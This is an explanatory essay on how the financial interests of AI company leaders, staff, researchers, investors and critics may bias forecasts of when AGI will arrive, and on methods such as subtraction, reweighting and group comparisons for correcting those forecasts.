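# Adjusting AGI forecasts for the financial interests of the people who make them

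## Who forecasts AGI and what they stand to gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, as do forecasts of when it will arrive. Governments, investors and students choosing a career all have reasons to want to know the date, but many of the people best placed to forecast it work for the companies building AGI, own shares in them, or earn money in some other way that depends on the answer. Finance and medicine have similar conflicts of interest. Stock analysts work for banks that do business with the firms they rate, and drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. Researchers in those fields have measured the resulting errors and devised corrections, some of which may also work for AGI forecasts.

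A timeline forecast gives a date for the arrival of AGI, or the probability that it will arrive by a certain date. A full forecast is a curve that gives this probability for every future year, and the median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Both numbers belong to the same forecast, so a headline could accurately cite either year. A median of 2033 means that the forecasters think AGI is as likely to arrive later as sooner, not that they expect it in 2033.

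### The forecasters

Company leaders usually predict AGI in loose terms, without giving a probability. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was "probably a handful of years away", meaning a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected models to "gradually get better than us at almost everything" over two or three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's presidential term. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected these remarks and pointed out that "a few years" is a convenient date because it is close enough to excite people but far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise by then.

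The researchers and engineers who train models at AI companies are a separate group, and their forecasts are poorly documented. Individuals post their dates online, but there seems to be no published survey from which to take a median. Forecasts by AI researchers in general are better documented, because Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people, inside and outside universities, who had recently published on AI. Other forecasters get attention for their skill at forecasting. They include the crowd on Metaculus and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on political questions but mostly know less about AI than the researchers do.

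*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a range for the leaders' most recent dates for AGI.

| Group | Forecast | Made in | What has to arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Within one to four years | Early 2026 | Varies with the speaker | Sarma and colleagues |
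| Company staff | No survey median | – | – | – |
| Published AI researchers | 50% by 2047 | 2023 | AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | 50% by 2033 | February 2026 | A system that meets four conditions, including general robotic skills | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters | 25% by about 2048 | 2022 | The same four conditions | 80,000 Hours |

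The rows are hard to compare. The 33 superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a much stronger interest in AI, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, using the same definition. Wording can matter more than who is answering. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is more than three times the range of dates in the table.

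### Kinds of stake

A stake is anything of financial value to the forecaster that depends on when AGI arrives or on when others expect it to. Others' expectations matter because most of the money changes hands long before anyone can check the forecast. For example, someone who buys shares today because AGI seems three years away pays the seller now, whether or not the forecast turns out to be right.

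Shares are the clearest example of what forecasters stand to gain. When Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026, Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million worth and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Those figures assume a price of $78 a share, then the top of the expected range. Each founder planned to sell roughly 1.4% of their stake, and a one percent move in the share price would change the value of the rest by about $180 million. Employees also hold shares, in smaller amounts. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported that OpenAI's share awards to its staff came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

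The companies also need to raise money, which gives their leaders a reason to sound confident beyond their own holdings. Business Today reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing over twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Spending on that scale requires investors who expect enormous revenues soon. Those investors need not expect AGI, though believing in it would help. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the sceptic's case in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), saying that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

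A salary is a weaker stake than a block of shares because it is usually paid whether or not the forecast was right, though it still depends on the employer's fortunes and goodwill. Yet Yann LeCun was Meta's salaried chief AI scientist when he said in early 2025, as Barfield reported, that nobody would reach human-level AI merely by building bigger large language models. Meta, like its rivals, was spending heavily on those models. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing a different approach. His company gains if investors come to share his doubts about language models. This new stake might now keep him from dropping those doubts, but it cannot have created them, because he voiced them while they were awkward for his employer.

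Grants create a less obvious interest, because many organisations that study AI risk depend on donations and their work looks more urgent if AGI is near. RAND's review is a useful example because its disclosures are good. Sarma and colleagues state that operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants paid for the research, and that donors have no influence over findings. They do not endorse a particular date for AGI. They also urge governments and philanthropists to fund more independent testing of AI systems, and they name RAND among the organisations that already do some of it. Nothing suggests that they slanted their conclusions. A financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it is not by itself evidence that the forecast is wrong.

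Writers and investors have stakes too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and then started an investment fund of the same name. A fund manager in that position can profit if the forecast is right, and also from the clients it attracts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has built books and a newsletter around criticism of the industry's claims. An author with that readership would risk losing some of it by announcing that the companies had been right. An author known for warning of imminent AGI would run the same risk by announcing that it was decades away.

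Financial interests don't always push forecasters towards early dates. The largest sums probably do favour early dates, because the companies building AGI are much larger than the start-ups, newsletters and grant programmes around them. But the direction of a given speaker's bias has to be judged from what that speaker owns, and sometimes one party has reasons to want both an early date and a late one.

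### A contract that turned on AGI

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and become the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause's wording through OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a poor test for a contract because it is hard to measure. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had adopted a financial definition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about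 $100 billion.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations and ended valuable rights that Microsoft held. But as an investor in OpenAI, Microsoft also gained whenever the public thought AGI was close.

The companies rewrote the terms twice within six months. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end Microsoft's access entirely. But if the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights, and OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft.

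The revenue share is reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the figure, and OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion. Had the October terms survived, a finding that AGI had arrived would have spared OpenAI roughly $2 billion a quarter in new obligations. An OpenAI executive who predicted AGI within two years would therefore also have been predicting that one of the company's larger expenses would end by then.

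OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that these terms had changed. Its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The person added that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

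Those April terms still held in late October 2026, when Microsoft reported its quarterly results. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in three months, almost 11% of its total revenue, and held 24% of OpenAI. The $10 billion combines OpenAI's revenue-share payments with its spending on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft did not give separate figures. On the published terms, neither company now gains or loses anything because somebody declares AGI. Microsoft still has the ordinary but substantial financial interest of a supplier and large shareholder.

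### The sums in late 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026) reported that by October the company was seeking about $30 billion more and had lowered the valuation under discussion from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It had at first hoped for $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). In November it raised $15 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, which makes Microsoft's 24% stake worth roughly $300 billion. OpenAI has postponed its share offering until 2027, citing its work on safety.

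*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that on 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion with all shares counted, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Underwriters often price a new issue low, so some of that 34% jump is routine. Still, Anthropic's models were the same on both days, and its valuation rose by about half a trillion dollars because buyers were willing to pay more. At the opening price, each founder's remaining stake was worth more than $25 billion.

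With so much depending on opinion, the founders would seem to have an incentive to promise AGI loudly. But ten weeks before the listing, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A reader can take this as candour, since he had a great deal to lose by it. Kersting had already suggested a less friendly reading of such warnings in 2025, arguing that a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to operate is also advertising the product's power and making the public dependent on the company. We can't tell from the essay alone which reading is right.

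The leaders and staff of AI companies see the results of unreleased models months before anyone else, and if AGI were two years away, they would probably be the first to have good evidence of it. They are also often the people with the most money at stake in what the public believes. Taking their dates at face value means trusting people who stand to gain from being believed, but ignoring the dates means discarding evidence that academics and superforecasters do not have. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders, though too optimistic, have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Neither course is obviously right, and the choice depends on how much of an early date comes from the speaker's financial interest and how much from what the speaker has seen.

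## How a financial stake can change a forecast

Suppose an engineer who owns shares in the AI company she works for tells a reporter that AGI will arrive in 2031. Her incentive bias is the difference between that date and the date she would have given with the same evidence and skill but nothing to gain from the answer. Nobody can observe the second date, so any correction has to estimate it indirectly.

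Her date may also differ from a professor's for reasons unrelated to money. Part of the difference is noise, or unsystematic error: she might have said 2032 on another day. Part may be honest error, such as underrating how long robotics will take. People without a stake can make the same error, and they can all make it at once. Part may be private information. If she has watched an unreleased model do a month of research unaided, she has good grounds for an earlier date than the professor's, and a correction that moved hers back towards his would discard that evidence.

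Averaging many forecasts reduces random error but not a bias that the forecasters share. With a hundred independent forecasts, the typical random error in the average is a tenth of that in a single forecast. But if financial stakes shift all hundred forecasts by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too, and the close agreement among the forecasts makes it look more reliable than it is. Biases from financial stakes cancel only if they pull in opposite directions with about equal force, and in AI the largest sums probably favour early dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks as well as incentives, which can push their errors the same way.

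### The parts of a stated date

A stated date is the sum of four parts:

*stated date = true date + ordinary error + effect of the stake on belief + deliberate distortion*

The true date is when AGI arrives under the speaker's own definition. The ordinary error is the error the speaker would make without a stake. It includes noise and honest mistakes, and good private information reduces it. The effect of the stake on belief is the number of years by which self-interest shifts the date the speaker sincerely expects. The deliberate distortion is the difference between the date the speaker expects and the date they state. The incentive bias is the effect on belief plus the deliberate distortion.

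Say AGI arrives in 2040. Without a stake, the engineer would have said 2036, so her ordinary error is four years too early. Her shares have led her to expect it in 2033, three years earlier still, and she tells the reporter 2031 because it sounds better, which adds two more years. Her incentive bias is those three years plus those two, or five years. Correcting perfectly for that bias would give 2036, which is still four years early.

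A bias can also improve a forecast. If the engineer's ordinary error had made her forecast five years too late, the same bias would have corrected it exactly. So a good record does not prove that a speaker is unbiased. 80,000 Hours rates company leaders' record on recent AI progress highly. Those leaders may have known more than others, or their stake may have pushed their forecasts in the direction that events happened to take.

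When a forecaster gives a whole probability curve, the sum applies to its median. A stake can also distort the rest of the curve, for instance by making the forecaster sound more certain than the evidence supports.

### Saying one date and believing another

Deliberate misreporting is the simplest way a financial stake can change a forecast. A founder might privately expect AGI in 2036 but tell investors 2031. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise, and that changes in AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. The paper's examples include Altman, who in September 2024 put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away and by January 2025 claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the argument is theoretical. The paper does not test whether dates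 change when a funding round opens, and a leader's date can also change because the models have improved.

When a financial stake changes someone's public forecast but not their private belief, readers can correct the forecast by removing the exaggeration. If founders typically give timelines five years shorter than they believe, adding five years recovers what they think. The size of the exaggeration is hard to estimate when leaders say "a few years" and give no probability.

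### Coming to believe the convenient date

A speaker with a stake may also be sincere. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of psychological research, Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She proposed that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting facts and do not realize that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. This gives them an "illusion of objectivity", but they give up the conclusion if they cannot find a respectable argument for it.

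People can make reasonable arguments for a wide range of AGI timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An engineer can emphasise whichever evidence supports the date they would prefer, such as how fast test scores are rising if they want AGI by 2031, or the tasks that models still fail if they want it in 2050.

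Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set an interest aside when they are paid to do so. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, which suggests that they had not merely been exaggerating for their clients. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

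How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Some received a flat fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some the hope of future business, and even those on a flat fee favoured their clients. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, it suggests that working for someone can be enough to bias a judgment. If so, an AI company employee who owns no shares may be as biased towards early dates as a colleague who owns many, and a correction based on the size of the shareholding would not account for this.

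Experiments on money alone have given mixed results. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices and asked them to predict a later one. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, "Bakers" earned more if it turned out low, and both groups earned a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers did from the same charts. The gap was wider for charts that left the students less certain, and it did not shrink when Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5. But Lahav and Santo (2022), in *Wishful betting*, also gave people a stake in the price of wheat and found that they bet more on the outcomes they wanted, but found no such shift in their beliefs.

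*Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports that when people in laboratory markets bet heavily on what they hoped for, others assumed they had more favorable information than they really had, so trading spread the bias instead of correcting it. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more robust signals about AGI, partly because investors are informed and have their own money at risk. Seybert's result is a reason to treat that signal more cautiously, since a large investment may partly reflect what the investor hopes for.

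None of these experiments involved AGI, or anyone with millions of dollars at stake. There is stronger evidence that loyalty to a client biases people's beliefs than that payment alone does, but many employees of AI companies have both loyalty to their company and a financial stake in it.

The analyst can also subtract the shift here, but has to estimate it as an average across many people, because the speaker cannot report her own, even if she is candid. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the idea of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Some people will resist it better than others, so the corrected date needs a wider margin of error than the original.

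### Taking the job because of the belief

Many people at an AI company may expect AGI early even if owning its shares has not changed anyone's forecast. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains how. A person's view of AGI depends partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated traits such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the AI field, and even more likely to work on AGI. The experts' dates are therefore probably earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned just as much, and AI Impacts thinks the difference could be decades.

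This skew is part of the ordinary error and the stake did not cause it, so correcting an individual's date for her stake would be a mistake. The analyst needs to correct the mix of speakers instead. AI Impacts looked at 41 public predictions made since 2000, of which 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everyone else. The count is old, but it shows how a plain average can give AGI researchers almost a third of the weight, although they are a small fraction of the people who could form an informed view. Reweighting would give each group a share that the analyst fixes in advance. But AGI researchers may also know the most, and cutting their weight would then discard private information. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason for their earlier dates.

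### Which forecasts the public hears

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why early dates also get more attention than late ones. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. People also like to say what they think others don't believe, which favours both unusually early and unusually late dates.

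Predictions that AI will *not* arrive by some date tend to go unrecorded. If ten authors write about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others will have no reason to. People who compile predictions can make this worse. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. One collection of predictions included Kurzweil's yes but left out Kapor's no.

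Financial interests can skew which forecasts the public hears even when the forecasters have no stake, because publishers, conference organisers and company press offices gain from attention and help decide who is heard. Suppose that half of 100 researchers expect AGI by 2035. If 40% of that half speak publicly and only 10% of the other half do, the public hears 20 early forecasts and 5 late ones. It then concludes that four in five researchers expect AGI by 2035, even though all 25 speakers may be honest and have no financial stake.

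Reweighting is the remedy here too. An analyst who knew how likely each kind of researcher was to speak could divide 20 by 0.4 and 5 by 0.1 to recover 50 of each. Analysts usually don't know those chances, so asking everyone is simpler. AI Impacts argues that surveys suffer less from publication bias because people mostly agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymous respondents have no position to promote.

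AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that publication bias makes the median date less than a decade too early. The estimate rests on old predictions and probably captures more than publication bias, because someone who exaggerates for investors has less reason to do so in an anonymous survey. Nobody can make the same comparison for the staff of AI companies, since there seems to be no published survey of them.

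### Forecasts that bring the date forward

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They cite Moore's Law as a precedent. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its planning around it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

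AGI forecasts may do less to fulfill themselves than the chipmakers' forecasts did. Chipmakers were extending a technology they already understood, whereas researchers disagree about whether today's methods lead to AGI. If these methods don't, spending more on them will do little to make AGI arrive sooner. An alarming forecast may also provoke regulation that delays AGI.

If a forecast attracts money that speeds up AGI, the true arrival date depends partly on the forecast. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2040 if nobody had promised it sooner. A founder predicts 2032 and raises tens of billions of dollars on that promise, and the money brings AGI forward to 2036. The forecast was four years too early, though it would have been eight years too early without the investment. An analyst who added the full eight years to the founder's date would get 2040, which is four years too late.

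Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different levels of investment. That question suits this channel, unlike subtraction or reweighting, because the founder's answer separates what he expects of the technology from what he expects of his investors.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer joins a laboratory because she expects AGI by 2031. She made her forecast before she had shares, so it needs no correction for them on the day she joins. There is still reason to reweight the laboratory's staff as a group, because expecting AGI soon can lead people to join. Suppose progress then disappoints, and a colleague with no stake moves from 2031 to 2040 while she stays at 2031. Her shares may now be biasing her even though her date hasn't changed. If she moves to 2029 instead, the new date alone doesn't show whether she has seen impressive private results or is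 talking herself into an earlier date.

A safety researcher depends on grants for urgent problems. Reweighting comes first, because she probably entered the field out of existing worry, and her funders may then have preferred her to calmer applicants. She also has a stake, since she might lose her next grant if she announced a date of 2060. Her incentive to give an early date may be weaker than the engineer's, though, because she can justify her work by how dangerous AGI would be as well as by how soon it would come. If she and the engineer both say 2031, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both have a reason to prefer an early date even though they work for different kinds of organisation.

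A founder whose start-up needs language models to fail gains if investors think that language models will never reach AGI, and also if they think his own method will get there soon. LeCun is in roughly this position, although he had doubts about language models before he started his company. A single correction won't work for such a founder, because his stake affects the two forecasts differently. It makes sense to ask him for a date for each method, and to expect his stake to push the date for language models later and the date for his own method earlier. Raising money can also help him reach AGI sooner with his own method.

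A critic who sells a sceptical newsletter has a financial reason to forecast later dates than the AI companies do, because his subscribers pay him to disagree with them. His forecasts seem to need the opposite correction from the engineer's, but the size of that correction depends on what the companies are forecasting. When they said 2040, he might have had to say 2070 to be a sceptic, but if they now say 2028, he can say 2040, and a correction based on his older forecasts would no longer fit. He may also write whenever a new model disappoints and stay quiet when one impresses, so readers would learn more by asking him for a probability than by counting his posts.

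## What differences between groups of forecasters can show

The simplest way to estimate incentive bias is to compare forecasters who have a financial stake with forecasters who don't. Suppose the median forecast for AGI is 2032 among AI company staff and 2042 among university researchers. An analyst could attribute the ten-year difference to bias and add ten years to any company employee's forecast. This method is tempting because it needs only a survey, and AGI has no agreed arrival date to check forecasts against.

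The ten years is a group gap, the difference between the typical forecasts of two groups, and a stake is only one of its possible causes. The others are the selection of optimists into AI companies, private information and different definitions of AGI. If the survey is large enough for random error to average out, then

*group gap = effect of the stake + selection + private information + definitions*

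The survey measures only the total ten-year gap, which the table splits among its causes in three different ways. The first four rows give the number of years by which each cause makes the company date earlier. For simplicity, the professors have no bias of their own.

| | Mostly money | Mostly knowledge | Opposing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Selection | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Private information | 0 | 7 | −6 |
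| Definitions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group gap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Company date without the stake | 2040 | 2032 | 2045 |
| Company date with only the private information kept | 2042 | 2035 | 2048 |

Under "opposing effects", the company staff know of a discouraging result, such as a training method that has stopped improving. This knowledge alone would make their forecast date six years later than the professors', but their financial stake moves it earlier by more than six years.

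The bottom row gives the date a reader would want, because it keeps what the staff know and removes everything else. It ranges from 2035 to 2048, although the survey answers are identical in all three cases. Adding ten years always gives 2042, which is right only if the staff know nothing useful that the professors don't. Surveying another ten thousand people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show which column is true. Statisticians call it an identification problem when several explanations predict the same data, so that the data can't show which is right.

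Finding no gap between the groups' forecasts would be just as ambiguous. The financial stake might have no effect, the forecasters who hold it might have discouraging private information that offsets its effect, or the professors might own shares too.

### AI Impacts' estimate from public statements

AI Impacts tried to estimate bias from the differences between groups, although it was looking at selection bias rather than financial bias. From each prediction in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions, it took the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for statements made since 2000.

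| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The AGI researchers' median forecast is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. The most optimistic members of the two groups differ by only about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty.

AI Impacts argues that these gaps set an upper limit on the selection bias. Selection should make AGI researchers' dates too early. Wishful thinking and other self-serving biases could do the same, and few things seem likely to make their dates too late. If all the causes make the dates earlier, no single cause can account for more than the whole gap. So selection probably makes AGI researchers' dates at most two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. The forecasts of AI researchers and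 everyone else differ by several more decades.

The argument assumes that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. This is plausible, and a later survey is consistent with it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two general conferences. Attending a conference doesn't give anyone a financial stake in AGI, so self-selection is a natural explanation, though more of the people at the human-level AI conference may also have worked on AGI for a living.

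The premise that nothing pushes AGI researchers towards later dates is much weaker. AI Impacts itself grants that expertise "could go either way". If knowing the obstacles well made AGI researchers' dates ten years later, selection and the other biases would have to add up to 28 years to produce an 18-year gap, and selection alone could exceed the supposed limit.

AI Impacts also has to assume that most of the bias lies with the AGI researchers, since the gap could equally come from undue pessimism among the people who stayed out of the field. It justifies this by pointing out that the group who stayed out is much larger. Suppose the ten most optimistic of 100 equally well-informed AI researchers go into AGI research, and their average date is 18 years earlier than that of the other 90. The ten are then 16.2 years earlier than the average of all 100, while the 90 are only 1.8 years later.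 This reasoning holds as long as the selected group is small. If half of the people who understand the most advanced models worked for AI companies, with the same 18-year gap, each half would be nine years from the overall average. Other AI researchers were probably also optimists before they entered the field, so comparing AGI researchers with them misses any bias the two groups share.

Finally, the limit is only as accurate as the measurement of the gap, which is based on just 13 statements from one group and 16 from the other. If the dates within each group had a standard deviation of 25 years, the difference between the two medians would have a standard error of about 12 years, and the true gap could be anything from zero to about 40 years. The speakers also made their predictions at different times, spread over at least 12 years, so some had seen much more progress than others. The median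 of 2101 for "others" is based on only six statements, and AI Impacts mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics held rather similar views.

These figures make a large selection effect plausible, but they don't set a firm upper limit on it. Similar comparisons wouldn't set a firm limit on incentive bias either, because company staff may have private reasons for pessimism. The futurists' median date was even earlier than the AGI researchers', which is hard to reconcile with the view that company pay explains early dates. But there were only six futurists in the group, and some futurists make a living from bold predictions.

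### How the question changes the date

Surveys can at least give everyone the same definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey described here. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AGI would have no special reason to answer. About 15% responded (2,778 people).

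The survey's medians of 2047 for machines that can do every *task* and 2116 for every *occupation* show how much wording can matter. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. They note that the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, including one in which respondents were asked to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

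An even smaller change of wording moved the date by 17 years. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a set of probabilities and asked in how many years AI would reach each one. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probability by each. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Because the versions were assigned at random, the two halves should have had much the same employers, shareholdings and knowledge. If one half had been company staff and the other half professors, an analyst could easily have attributed the gap to financial interests.

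The difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has shrunk but is still large. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, from 1,580 respondents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found something similar in 2018. Their respondents expected AI to be able to do 90% of human tasks, which would include most of what people pictured as AGI, in 25 years, and 99% in 50.

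In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using a looser definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such a system already exists and another 44% expected one within five years. AI had improved a great deal since December 2024, and the sample was small, so the definition doesn't explain the whole difference from 2042. But a founder who uses the Cybernews definition and a professor who is thinking of every human occupation could differ by decades without either being biased. Until both have answered the same question, the gap between their dates is very weak evidence about whether the founder's shares affected the forecast.

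### Comparing industry with academia

Grace and colleagues did not publish separate arrival dates for respondents in industry and in universities. They did check whether dates varied with several personal characteristics, and most, including years in the field and number of citations, made no statistically significant difference. The clear exception was where respondents took their first degree, which has no obvious connection to money. Those who took it in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than those who took it elsewhere.

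In one survey, the median respondent in industry gave a 12.75% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and the median academic gave 10%. Both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A financial stake might make people slightly more hopeful about the technology, but a difference of less than three percentage points makes a large effect on this question unlikely. The comparison also doesn't cover forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

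Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online for others to analyse. But a label such as "industry" is a poor measure of financial stake, because it covers both a founder of Anthropic and an engineer who improves a supermarket's inventory forecasts. Shareholdings would be a much more useful measure, but few people disclose them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, divided 111 respondents by role and asked them to rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

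| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |

In the survey, people in industry were slightly less keen than academics on the methods their companies use, the opposite of what we would expect if working in industry made people expect AGI soon. Safety researchers differed from both groups. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which suggests that selection explains the difference, though they may also depend on funders who reward urgency. The survey included at most about 18 people from industry, so it could have missed a real difference. Its statement about how far away AGI is also combines an opinion about timing with one about whether to worry, and someone can expect AGI in 30 years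 and still worry about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, LEAP, that is better designed for comparing groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The questions are precise enough to check later, such as what share of American working hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. Because everyone answers the same questions, differing definitions should explain little of any gap between groups.

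Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were "small and rarely statistically significant". Disagreement between individual experts still accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. So most of the disagreement between experts comes from something other than the kind of institution they work for.

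This is the best evidence here against a large industry-wide bias, but most of the questions concern AI's progress and effects rather than the date of AGI, and the groups are based on profession rather than shareholdings. Employees of AI companies might also answer a careful monthly questionnaire more soberly than a reporter's question. If so, the result is better evidence of what they believe than of what they tell the public.

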